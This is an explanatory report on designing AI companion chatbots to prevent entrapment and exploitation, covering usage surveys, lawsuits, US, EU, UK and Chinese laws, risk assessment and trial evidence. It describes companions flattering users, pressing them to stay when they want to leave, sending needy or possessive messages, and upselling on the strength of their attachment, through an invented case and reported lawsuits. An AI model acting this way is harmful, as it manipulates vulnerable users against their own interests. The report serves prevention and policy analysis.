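# Designing AI companions to prevent entrapment and exploitation

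## What AI companions are and how they can trap or exploit users

An AI companion is a chatbot able to sustain a personal relationship with a user across conversations, whether or not it is sold for that purpose. A large language model (software that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next) replies to the user as a friend, partner, mentor or fictional character would. The company or person that makes the chatbot available is its operator. Many people use these products and like them. Some have come to serious harm while using them, and since 2024 bereaved families and state governments in the United States have sued operators. Designers face the dangers that users cannot easily leave a product and that their trust in it is used against them.

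### The products and their users

Some companions are dedicated apps. Replika, for example, gives each user one companion to name and get to know over months. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported in an advisory that there were more than 100 AI companions by early 2025. Many were free, and some offered sexually explicit conversation, particularly to paying subscribers.

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 as a platform where people talk to many different characters. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes these characters as largely user-made in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. An operator whose safety checks cover only characters written by its own staff will therefore miss most of the characters its users meet.

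General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the third route into AI companionship, and probably the least deliberate. Someone may start using one for homework and end up talking to it about a divorce. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a study body of the Virginia legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that there is no policy benefit in separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company, since the risks come from the underlying model and the design features. This seems right, because a definition based on marketing would exclude ChatGPT, the product at issue in one of the two best-known lawsuits.

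Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend a good deal on what the survey asks. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI companions, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so the stereotype of the friendless user does not fit most of them. A separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

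Estimates for adults are rougher. JCOTS cites a Pew survey as showing that 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, but that figure may be the sum of two results, 10% and 4%, in which case it counts some people twice. JCOTS also cites a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute in which around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. None of these percentages measures attachment, because someone who tried a companion twice out of curiosity and someone who talks to one every night can both answer yes.

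### What entrapment and exploitation mean

"Entrapment" and "exploitation" have no standard definitions in this field. The glossary in the JCOTS report, for example, defines companion chatbots and dark patterns but neither of these terms. In this report, entrapment means that a product's design makes it hard for users to stop or cut back when they want to or are being harmed. Exploitation means that the operator or a third party uses a person's trust, attachment or vulnerability to take money, data, attention or sexual content from them.

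Entrapment and exploitation can occur separately. A free companion with no advertising might trap a user who badly wants to quit, and a fraudster's chatbot might take someone's savings in one evening and vanish. Long hours of use alone don't prove either. They may be a sign of emotional reliance, which means depending on the companion for comfort or decisions to a degree that displaces other relationships or weakens control over use. But a housebound person who talks to a companion for four hours a day, enjoys it and could stop tomorrow does not meet the definition of entrapment.

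The last clause of that definition is the hard part. If a user is content but someone else judges that the product is harming them, calling it entrapment gives others grounds to interfere when the user hasn't asked them to. Most people will accept that for a 13-year-old, but for an adult it needs stronger evidence of harm and of the design's part in it.

A dark pattern is a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, such as hiding the cancellation button behind three menus. Dark patterns can trap users, but AI companions can also trap them in ways that look much more like good service.

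### How ordinary business choices lead there

In 2025 Character.AI earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Revenue was about $30 million a year, and the platform had 20 million monthly users. If subscriptions had supplied all of that revenue, roughly 250,000 people would have been paying, a little over 1% of users. A business like this depends on the small group who care enough to pay, and it earns about $120 from a subscriber who stays for a year, compared with $10 from one who leaves after a month.

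A company that charges a flat fee for an AI companion earns money when users renew. An extra hour of chat brings in no revenue and uses computing power. But the company may still want users to chat longer, because it can measure hours daily and take them as a sign that a user will renew, and because free users who stay may later subscribe. An operator that sells advertising or needs to show investors growth also has a direct interest in how much time users spend.

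Training can also push a model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers adjust it, commonly by asking people to rate or compare replies and then making the preferred kind more likely. People tend to like agreement and praise, so the model can learn to flatter even if nobody instructs it to. If the operator also treats longer conversations as better, the model can learn to prolong them in the same way. Operators publish little about how far they do this with companions.

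The persona makes the flattery seem to come from someone who cares. A name, a face, a voice and lines such as "I missed you" encourage users to treat the companion as they would a person, including being reluctant to hurt its feelings by leaving. JCOTS uses the term "emulated empathy" for model-generated language that evokes an emotional response but has no human understanding or experience behind it.

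Persistent memory, the companion's use of earlier conversations in later ones, makes the relationship feel continuous. It also makes leaving expensive, because a rival product knows nothing about the user's mother's illness or the bad year at school. And it amounts to a list of the things that move this particular person. (Retention is a separate matter: how long the operator stores data, whether or not the companion can use it. A companion can "forget" a confession that stays on a server for years.)

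Last, the companion is always available. Human friends get tired or have to go to work, which ends many conversations that would otherwise continue. A chatbot has no such limits unless its developers add them.

An invented case shows how these pieces fit together. Dana, 19, has failed an exam and opens her companion app at one in the morning. She writes that she can't tell her friends because they would think she was stupid. The companion, which she has named Theo, answers, "You're not stupid. They've never seen how hard you try. I have." The next night she finds a message from Theo: "I kept thinking about your exam. Have you told your mum, or is it still just us?" Three weeks later, Dana writes that she ought to sleep, and perhaps see people at the weekend. Theo replies, "Of course. It's only that last time you went out, you came home crying. Stay ten minutes?" She stays for an hour, and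 then the app offers her voice calls for $9.99 a month so that she can fall asleep to Theo's voice.

Training on approval would favour the first reply, which comforts Dana and criticises her friends without evidence. The companion's memory lets it ask about her mother and remind her of the bad evening. Entrapment begins with the request for ten more minutes, because Dana has said she wants to stop and the product tries to keep her there. Researchers have recorded similar replies to goodbyes in commercial apps. The offer of the call is exploitation because of when it is made and what it draws on. The same call, sold at noon from a settings page, would be an ordinary purchase. All of this could happen without anyone at the company wishing Dana harm.

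This mechanism is plausible and individual cases fit it, but nobody knows how often it happens to real users. eSafety warns that companions can lead to dependency and that attachment can lead to excessive spending on "exclusive" features, but its advisory gives no rates for either. JCOTS associates four design features with emotional harm: sycophancy, human-like design, prolonging conversations and weak ways to disengage. It finds little evidence so far that these features cause harm across the population rather than just occur alongside it. Trials of psychological effects can settle part of this question.

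### What users get from companions

People who use AI companions say they feel heard and less lonely, and they value being able to say things they would not say to anyone they know. Crossmap News reported that most people with an AI companion in the Young Life survey said they opened up to it more readily than to some friends or family members. But in the Gallup study, only 12% of people with AI friends in Poland rated the relationship as high quality, compared with almost half in Australia, and in most countries the most common rating was middling.

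Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gault quotes Gallup's researchers as saying that their findings cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. If lonely people turn to AI, using a companion would be a symptom of loneliness and might even help. A designer who treats the correlation as proof of harm could take away something useful from the people with the fewest alternatives.

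Every safeguard risks taking away something users value, because the features that trap people are largely the ones they enjoy. If a companion has no memory, a grieving user has to explain the death again each night. A nightly limit cuts off people with insomnia as well as compulsive users, and an identity check may drive away someone who confides in the app because they can stay anonymous.

### Safety by design

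Safety by design means anticipating harms and building in protections before release, instead of reacting to complaints. eSafety asks companies to apply it by "embedding safety into the design of AI companions at every stage". The safety by design principles are guidance, but eSafety points to its powers to compel companies under Australia's Online Safety Act, including through industry codes and standards.

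In Dana's case the approach would mean that, before launch, the operator asked who was likely to open the app at one in the morning and what the model would write to them. The answers could lead to several kinds of protection:

- age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range, including documents, facial estimation, behavioural inference and signals from a device
- friction, a deliberate interruption, delay or limit that makes a user reconsider continuing
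- escalation, a move from an ordinary reply to a stronger response, such as a crisis line, human review, or contact with a relative or emergency service

The operator would also have to estimate how often each detector flags a case wrongly, such as by classing an adult as a child. Even a good detector will produce many of these false positives when a companion has millions of users.

The case for adding protections before release is strong when someone could die, because a complaint would then come too late. But designers have to anticipate harms on thin evidence. JCOTS notes both the lack of independent safety testing for commercial chatbots and the risk of legislating untested remedies. Protections that operators add before release can be as wrong as those they add later, so they need testing too.

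### The lawsuits

Two cases, each concerning a teenager's suicide, did much to bring the subject to legislators' attention. No court has decided in either case whether a chatbot caused the death.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died as a result of extensive and intimate interactions with chatbots on the platform. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

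In January 2026, the parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* agreed to settle before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants also settled four other cases.

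By then Character.AI had changed its product, announcing in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November. The Kentucky Attorney General is suing the company, alleging weak content filters and missing parental controls, and says minors kept access to other harmful features. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it named a buyer for the platform. The deal includes 21 million user accounts and still faces a court hearing this month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

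*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general assistant, ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. The parents argue that the chatbot is a defective product, and their claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

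OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The two accounts could both be accurate, since a chatbot can give a boy a helpline number 100 times and still keep him talking to it instead of to his parents. A trial would have to determine whether that happened.

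No trial date is known. In January 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with about a dozen similar suits in a single San Francisco proceeding; Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from 14 October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the group. On the same day eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. The attorneys general cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. This resembles the mechanism in Dana's story, and it too is only an allegation so far.

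State legislatures acted before any verdict. According to JCOTS, more than 30 states had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 by the end of July, and 16 states had passed one.

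## Finding out which laws apply

An operator can work out its legal duties by asking whether its product meets a law's definition, where its users are, whether it allows children, and when each duty starts. The answers differ between jurisdictions and keep changing. By November 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 US states that year.

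### Does the product meet the definition?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do: give "adaptive, human-like responses", meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. California's second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", keeps the same definition.

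New York has two laws that differ widely in scope. The earlier one covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. According to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, these systems remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the newer law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users, so a product can qualify even if it has no memory and never discusses emotions. Bots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Internal business systems are also exempt.

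China's interim measures on human-like AI services cover only sustained emotional interaction.

Suppose a company sells a general assistant called Juniper as a productivity tool. It writes code, explains homework and remembers earlier chats. It is friendly, but it asks about feelings only if the user brings them up.

California's laws probably cover Juniper, because a lonely user could talk to it every evening and it would remember the last conversation. The productivity exemption doesn't apply, because people can use Juniper for other things. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read the legal definition the same way and expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

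S9051B clearly covers Juniper, because Juniper will discuss anything. New York's earlier law probably does not, because Juniper asks no unprompted emotional questions. China's measures probably do not apply while Juniper sticks to code and homework, but they could if it had a mode in which it acted as a nightly confidant.

If the company removes Juniper's memory, the argument that California's law covers it becomes much weaker, because Juniper can no longer carry a relationship from one conversation to the next. Removing the memory does not change Juniper's position under S9051B. It would also make little difference in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover any bot that simulates human conversation, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

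### Where are the users, and who is the operator?

The user's location matters more than the company's. California's laws apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. New York's S9051B treats conduct as wholly outside the state when the user is physically elsewhere. The bill therefore covers a Californian teenager on a school trip to Manhattan but not a New York teenager on holiday in Florida. An operator that cannot locate its users reliably has to apply the strictest rules to everyone or accept some legal risk. Locating users more precisely intrudes further on their privacy.

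A company can be an operator without having built the model. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that a brand that uses a licensed model in its own chat window should not assume that only its vendor is responsible for compliance. S9051B also voids contract terms that waive liability for a violation.

### Does the product admit children?

Adam's Law lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that identifies and excludes children has to do little more than publish how it checks ages, but one that admits children must meet the full set of duties.

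New York's S9051B lists a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims of human emotion and the use of personal information from earlier sessions. Operators must withhold these features from every user until an approved age check shows that the user is an adult. An adult who declines the check therefore gets the child's version, and an operator cannot avoid the law by never asking users' ages.

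In most of the other states that Tobey and colleagues compared, the rules for children apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to realise, that a user is a child. Operators in Colorado and Georgia must also estimate users' ages, though in Georgia the extent of this duty depends on the risk that users will reach sexually explicit content. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion at all if the operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

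### The main laws compared

Tobey and colleagues list 12 states while JCOTS counts 16, partly because Tobey and colleagues leave out laws that cover only mental health bots. The penalty below for New York's earlier law comes from Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and the terms of SB 1119 come from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Law | Scope | Start | Enforcer | Penalty |
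|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | The same chatbots; most duties apply only if children may use them | 1 January 2027 for determining age; 1 July 2027 for most other duties | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; actual damages in private suits |
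| New York's earlier companion law | Systems simulating a sustained human relationship | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
| New York S9051B | Generative AI giving "ongoing, adaptive responses" | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, restitution and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Bots that simulate human conversation | 2027 | Varies by state | Varies by state |
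| Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Mostly bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship | Hawaii in force; the others in 2027 | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| China's interim measures | Sustained emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities | Warnings, correction orders and suspension of service in the December 2025 draft |
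| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | Online services that could expose children to pornography, self-harm content and similar material, including AI companions | 9 March 2026 | eSafety | Up to A$49.5 million |

Where the terms of state laws vary, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies to expect statutory damages, possible class actions and closer attention from attorneys general.

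If an operator negligently left one required setting off for 10,000 Californian children, prosecutors could seek up to $50 million in penalties. In New York, the total depends largely on what counts as a violation, which S9051B does not define. If every flattering reply to a child counted separately, the penalties for 1,000 replies could reach $25 million. Private plaintiffs under Adam's Law have a harder case to make because they must show actual harm, which means more than $1,000 for financial harm or serious distress for emotional harm.

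Operators should work from the final text of each law, since summaries often describe earlier drafts. For example, GovBuddy's summary of SB 1119 mentions an annual risk assessment, but the enacted text printed below the summary requires an assessment before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot.

### Two start dates to check

New York's S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027 under section 3 of the signed bill, and the state has not postponed it. LaCasse reported the same date in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* on the day of signing. New York could still change the date through a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that revises a signed bill. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mentions this route for this year's AI bills. Operators should plan for 1 January and check for amendments.

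For 181 days in 2027, California's companion laws will lack three special rules for known minors. SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the user is talking to AI, to suggest a break at least every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. Section 1 of Adam's Law deletes all three rules. It has no delayed date, so the deletion takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the sections that replace the rules don't become operative until 1 July.

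During the gap, operators must still correct a reasonable user's false belief that the chatbot is human, maintain a protocol for suicidal users and warn that companions may not suit some minors. The duty to determine users' ages also starts on 1 January. Operators may instead give everyone the children's protections, but the sections containing those protections will not yet be in effect. The law does not make clear what operators who choose this option must do before July.

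The gap is probably an accident. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that SB 1119 and SB 243 would impose different standards for notices to minors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee suggested aligning the two laws, and legislators then removed the older rules without keeping them in force until July. An operator that already has SB 243's protections for minors would save little by switching them off for six months, and would look very bad if a child were harmed during that time.

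### US federal law and the threat to state laws

The United States has no federal statute specifically for AI companions. Operators are still subject to general federal law, including the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices and the rules on collecting data from children under 13. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) said that Congress was doing little to regulate AI in late October, and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either.

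In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also proposed that Congress override some state AI laws, but not those on child safety, which makes most companion laws less obvious targets.

According to AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation*, the Justice Department has intervened in litigation over Colorado's general AI Act, SB 24-205, and enforcement of the Act has been paused. Colorado's chatbot law is a separate statute, so the pause may not cover it.

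### The UK and the EU

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, so a platform where users publish their own characters is likely covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers a private chat with one company's bot. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, and operators with British users need to check how much of that is now in force. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

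The EU's AI Act has no separate category for companions. It requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. National authorities enforce both rules against companies. The disclosure duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement shortly before then to amend parts of the Act, so operators should take their dates from the amended text.

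### Are the laws too broad?

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that New York's bill would cover tutoring tools, coding assistants and many other products that don't pose the dangers companions do. Some of its complaints concern an earlier draft, since the final law does not forbid a chatbot to use the word "I" or let private plaintiffs sue. But the definition is still very wide and schools are not exempt, so the law covers a reading tutor that can also chat about football.

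A tutor covered by the law can keep operating without the listed features, but some of those features are useful. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a sweet containing peanuts. The rule on personal information from earlier sessions might stop the chatbot from using the previous day's conversation to warn the child. The forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or forbidden flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst there, told the Associated Press that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

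Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, answered critics by citing deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Those deaths are a good reason to act, but they don't explain why the law has to cover a reading tutor. The attorney general could reduce some of the uncertainty through regulations, but could also use the same power to name more unsafe features.

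California's legislators conceded more to their critics. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companions foreseeably capable of specified harms, because it might have amounted to a total ban on companions for minors. Adam's Law instead requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against a list of behaviours. After industry groups called a draft ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective, legislators changed the wording to cover praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". Applying the new wording still takes judgement, but an operator can defend itself by showing what it did to prevent a bad reply. S9051B has no comparable defence, and Brinsa notes that it is unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

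TechNet also objected to time limits that would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school. Legislators kept the limits as defaults that a parent can change, which will not help a teenager whose parent never links an account.

### Do they restrict free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and these laws restrict what chatbots may tell people. The California committee's staff argued that a model's output is not necessarily anyone's protected expression, because no person chose the words. They relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that protection may weaken as an AI system operates with less human direction.

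This argument is weaker for some companions than for others. The committee also cites legal scholars who think a model's output may be protected speech for people who carefully craft it to express their own views. Someone who has written a character's personality and opening lines has a better claim to that protection than a company whose assistant generates unscripted replies. Users may also have a right to receive what a chatbot produces, whoever or whatever wrote it.

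The staff added that the California bill targets "narrow specified abhorrent content" that would probably make an adult criminally or civilly liable if they directed it at a child. That is true of some items on the list, such as sexual material, but the list also includes flattery, which adults may lawfully direct at children. The argument is even weaker for New York's ban on outputs framed as personal opinions.

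Courts have settled little about how free speech protections apply to AI companions. The early ruling against Character.AI's free speech defence in *Garcia* concerned a product liability suit and does not bind other courts. A statute that lists forbidden kinds of statement restricts content more directly than a product liability claim does, so it may face a stricter test.

Age checks raise a separate free speech problem because they also burden adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The state's interest was in keeping sexual material from minors, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that remembers users' personal troubles and checks in on them.

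## Assessing the risks and choosing what to optimise

The risk assessment that Adam's Law requires before release is worth writing outside California too, because a design is much easier to change before many people are attached to it. The assessment sets out who will use the product, how each feature could hurt them, how likely and serious that harm is, and what the operator will do about it. The operator also has to decide what the product is meant to achieve, because a careful assessment does little good if the company then trains the model to keep people talking.

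### Writing the assessment

Wren is a hypothetical app with 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 80,000 (8%) are under 18. Each user has one companion, which remembers earlier conversations. Wren's operator now wants the companion to send messages first, for example to ask how a job interview went.

The team should start with particular groups, since the average user is rarely the one who gets hurt. For each group it writes out the steps by which the new feature could do harm. "Increases dependence" is too vague to act on. "A message arrives at 11 p.m., the user opens it, and the conversation runs until two" tells an engineer what to change. Part of Wren's assessment might look like this, with likelihoods that are only the team's guesses until it has data:

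| Users | Route to harm | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults trying to cut back | A message arrives after they have decided to stop, and they go back | 2% of 920,000, or 18,400 a week | Moderate: lost time and sleep | Send nothing after a user asks for a break |
| Under-18s | A message late on a school night restarts a conversation | 5% of 80,000, or 4,000 a week | Moderate, and worse if repeated | Send nothing overnight |
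| Bereaved users | The companion asks after someone who has died | 0.1% of all users, or 1,000 a week | Usually brief distress | Keep family and health out of unprompted messages |
| Users thinking of suicide | A cheerful message ignores what they wrote the night before | Unknown | Possible death | Check recent conversations before sending, and escalate |

A simpler rule than ranking every row by likelihood times severity is to require a mitigation before launch for any route that could end in death, and to rank the others by how many people they affect and how badly. Multiplying likelihood by severity would require the team to decide how many lost nights of sleep equal one death, and nobody has a defensible number for that. Something that happens to one user in 100,000 each week sounds rare, but it happens to ten Wren users every week.

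Each mitigation needs a named person responsible for it and a date for checking against data whether it works. The team should write down in advance what result would make it drop the feature, because dropping a feature gets much harder once it is popular.

### Tracing a harm back to its cause

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme for finding routes to harm that a team might otherwise miss. It links causes in a product's design and business to traits of the companion, and those traits to harms. Eight causes recur, including commercial incentives, short design cycles and training goals based on engagement. The eleven kinds of harm range from lost time and money to death. The paper analyses four traits in detail and fourteen others briefly.

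One of the four traits is "high attachment anxiety". A companion with it sends needy messages, expresses distress when the user is offline and reacts badly when the user mentions other people. One Replika user reported that the companion had said several times it would prefer the user not to date anyone else.

Wren's team could produce this trait without meaning to. Suppose it tries several wordings for the new messages and keeps whichever gets the most replies. "Did I do something wrong?" may well get more replies than "Hope the interview went well", because people answer someone who seems hurt. After a few rounds, Wren has a needy companion, and some users start to leave dinner early to reassure it. They lose some control over their evenings, and their friends see less of them.

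The team can step in at each point along this path. It can remove the cause by no longer choosing messages by reply rate. It can test for the trait by running conversations in which the user mentions a date or goes away for a week, and counting the needy replies. And it can look for the harm by asking users whether they have cancelled plans because of the companion.

Removing one cause of possessive behaviour may not be enough to prevent it. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that he was not happily married, because he was not with the chatbot. Bing was a search product, so a wish to sell companionship probably doesn't explain this. Knox and colleagues suggest that models can pick up possessive behaviour from the jealous characters and forum posts in their training data. Some users also choose possessive companions. Character.AI, for example, hosted a character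 called "possessive boyfriend". The scheme classes this cause as "first-order agency", which means serving what people want now at the expense of what they want for themselves overall, like giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding and useful. Wren might do most users some good and still fail it, if a version without the needy messages would do them as much good. The scheme's weakness is that its links are hypotheses, as Knox and colleagues say. A team can use it to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how often they occur.

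### What the trials have found

Four randomised trials help to fill in the likelihood column, though none of them fills it in completely.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran one of the larger trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but they may have been struggling already. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results don't show how they would have fared without one.

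In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their social lives, but the scale didn't distinguish those who felt helped from those who felt harmed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is decent evidence against the view that companions hook anyone who tries them. It is less informative about people who seek one out, and only about 90 participants used Replika. If Replika seriously harmed one user in 100, there would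 be a 40% chance that nobody in a group that small was seriously harmed.

In a 2026 trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a fall of around 9%. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than the diary, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suspects that people also need the chance to give support. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of people to meet and that companions might do more for isolated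 older people.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial for Wren's purposes. The researchers altered a language model's internal activations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

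Kirk and colleagues separated liking the AI from wanting it. They measured liking by ratings after each conversation, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions made people sadder at parting, and by the end had made them keener to seek AI companionship. Four weeks with these versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up in marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

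About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one more case per 23 people than the cold versions did, and one more per 11 when the conversations were also personal. Applying those ratios to Wren's 920,000 adults gives between 40,000 and 84,000 extra cases.

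Wren's team should not enter that as a count of dependent users. The pattern is a trend in a few weeks of ratings, which some people will show by chance, and the comparison is with a deliberately cold model that few people would choose as a companion. But the estimate is a good reason to test how warm Wren should be before launch. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. Letting the model use earlier chats had mostly no effect, so a team that deletes memory but leaves the persona alone may do little to reduce attachment, although a month may be too short for memory to matter.

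### Does loneliness come first?

Longer studies follow people who chose to use companions, which is closer to real life but makes cause and effect harder to establish. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to stay heavy users. Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of that association.

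That fits the worry that companions crowd out friends, but it also fits people losing touch with friends and then talking to a chatbot more. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as final wellbeing, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. The links are also small, and 63% of participants dropped out, with heavy users less likely to return. Many people do leave Character.AI; 108 of the 439 participants who returned had stopped using it.

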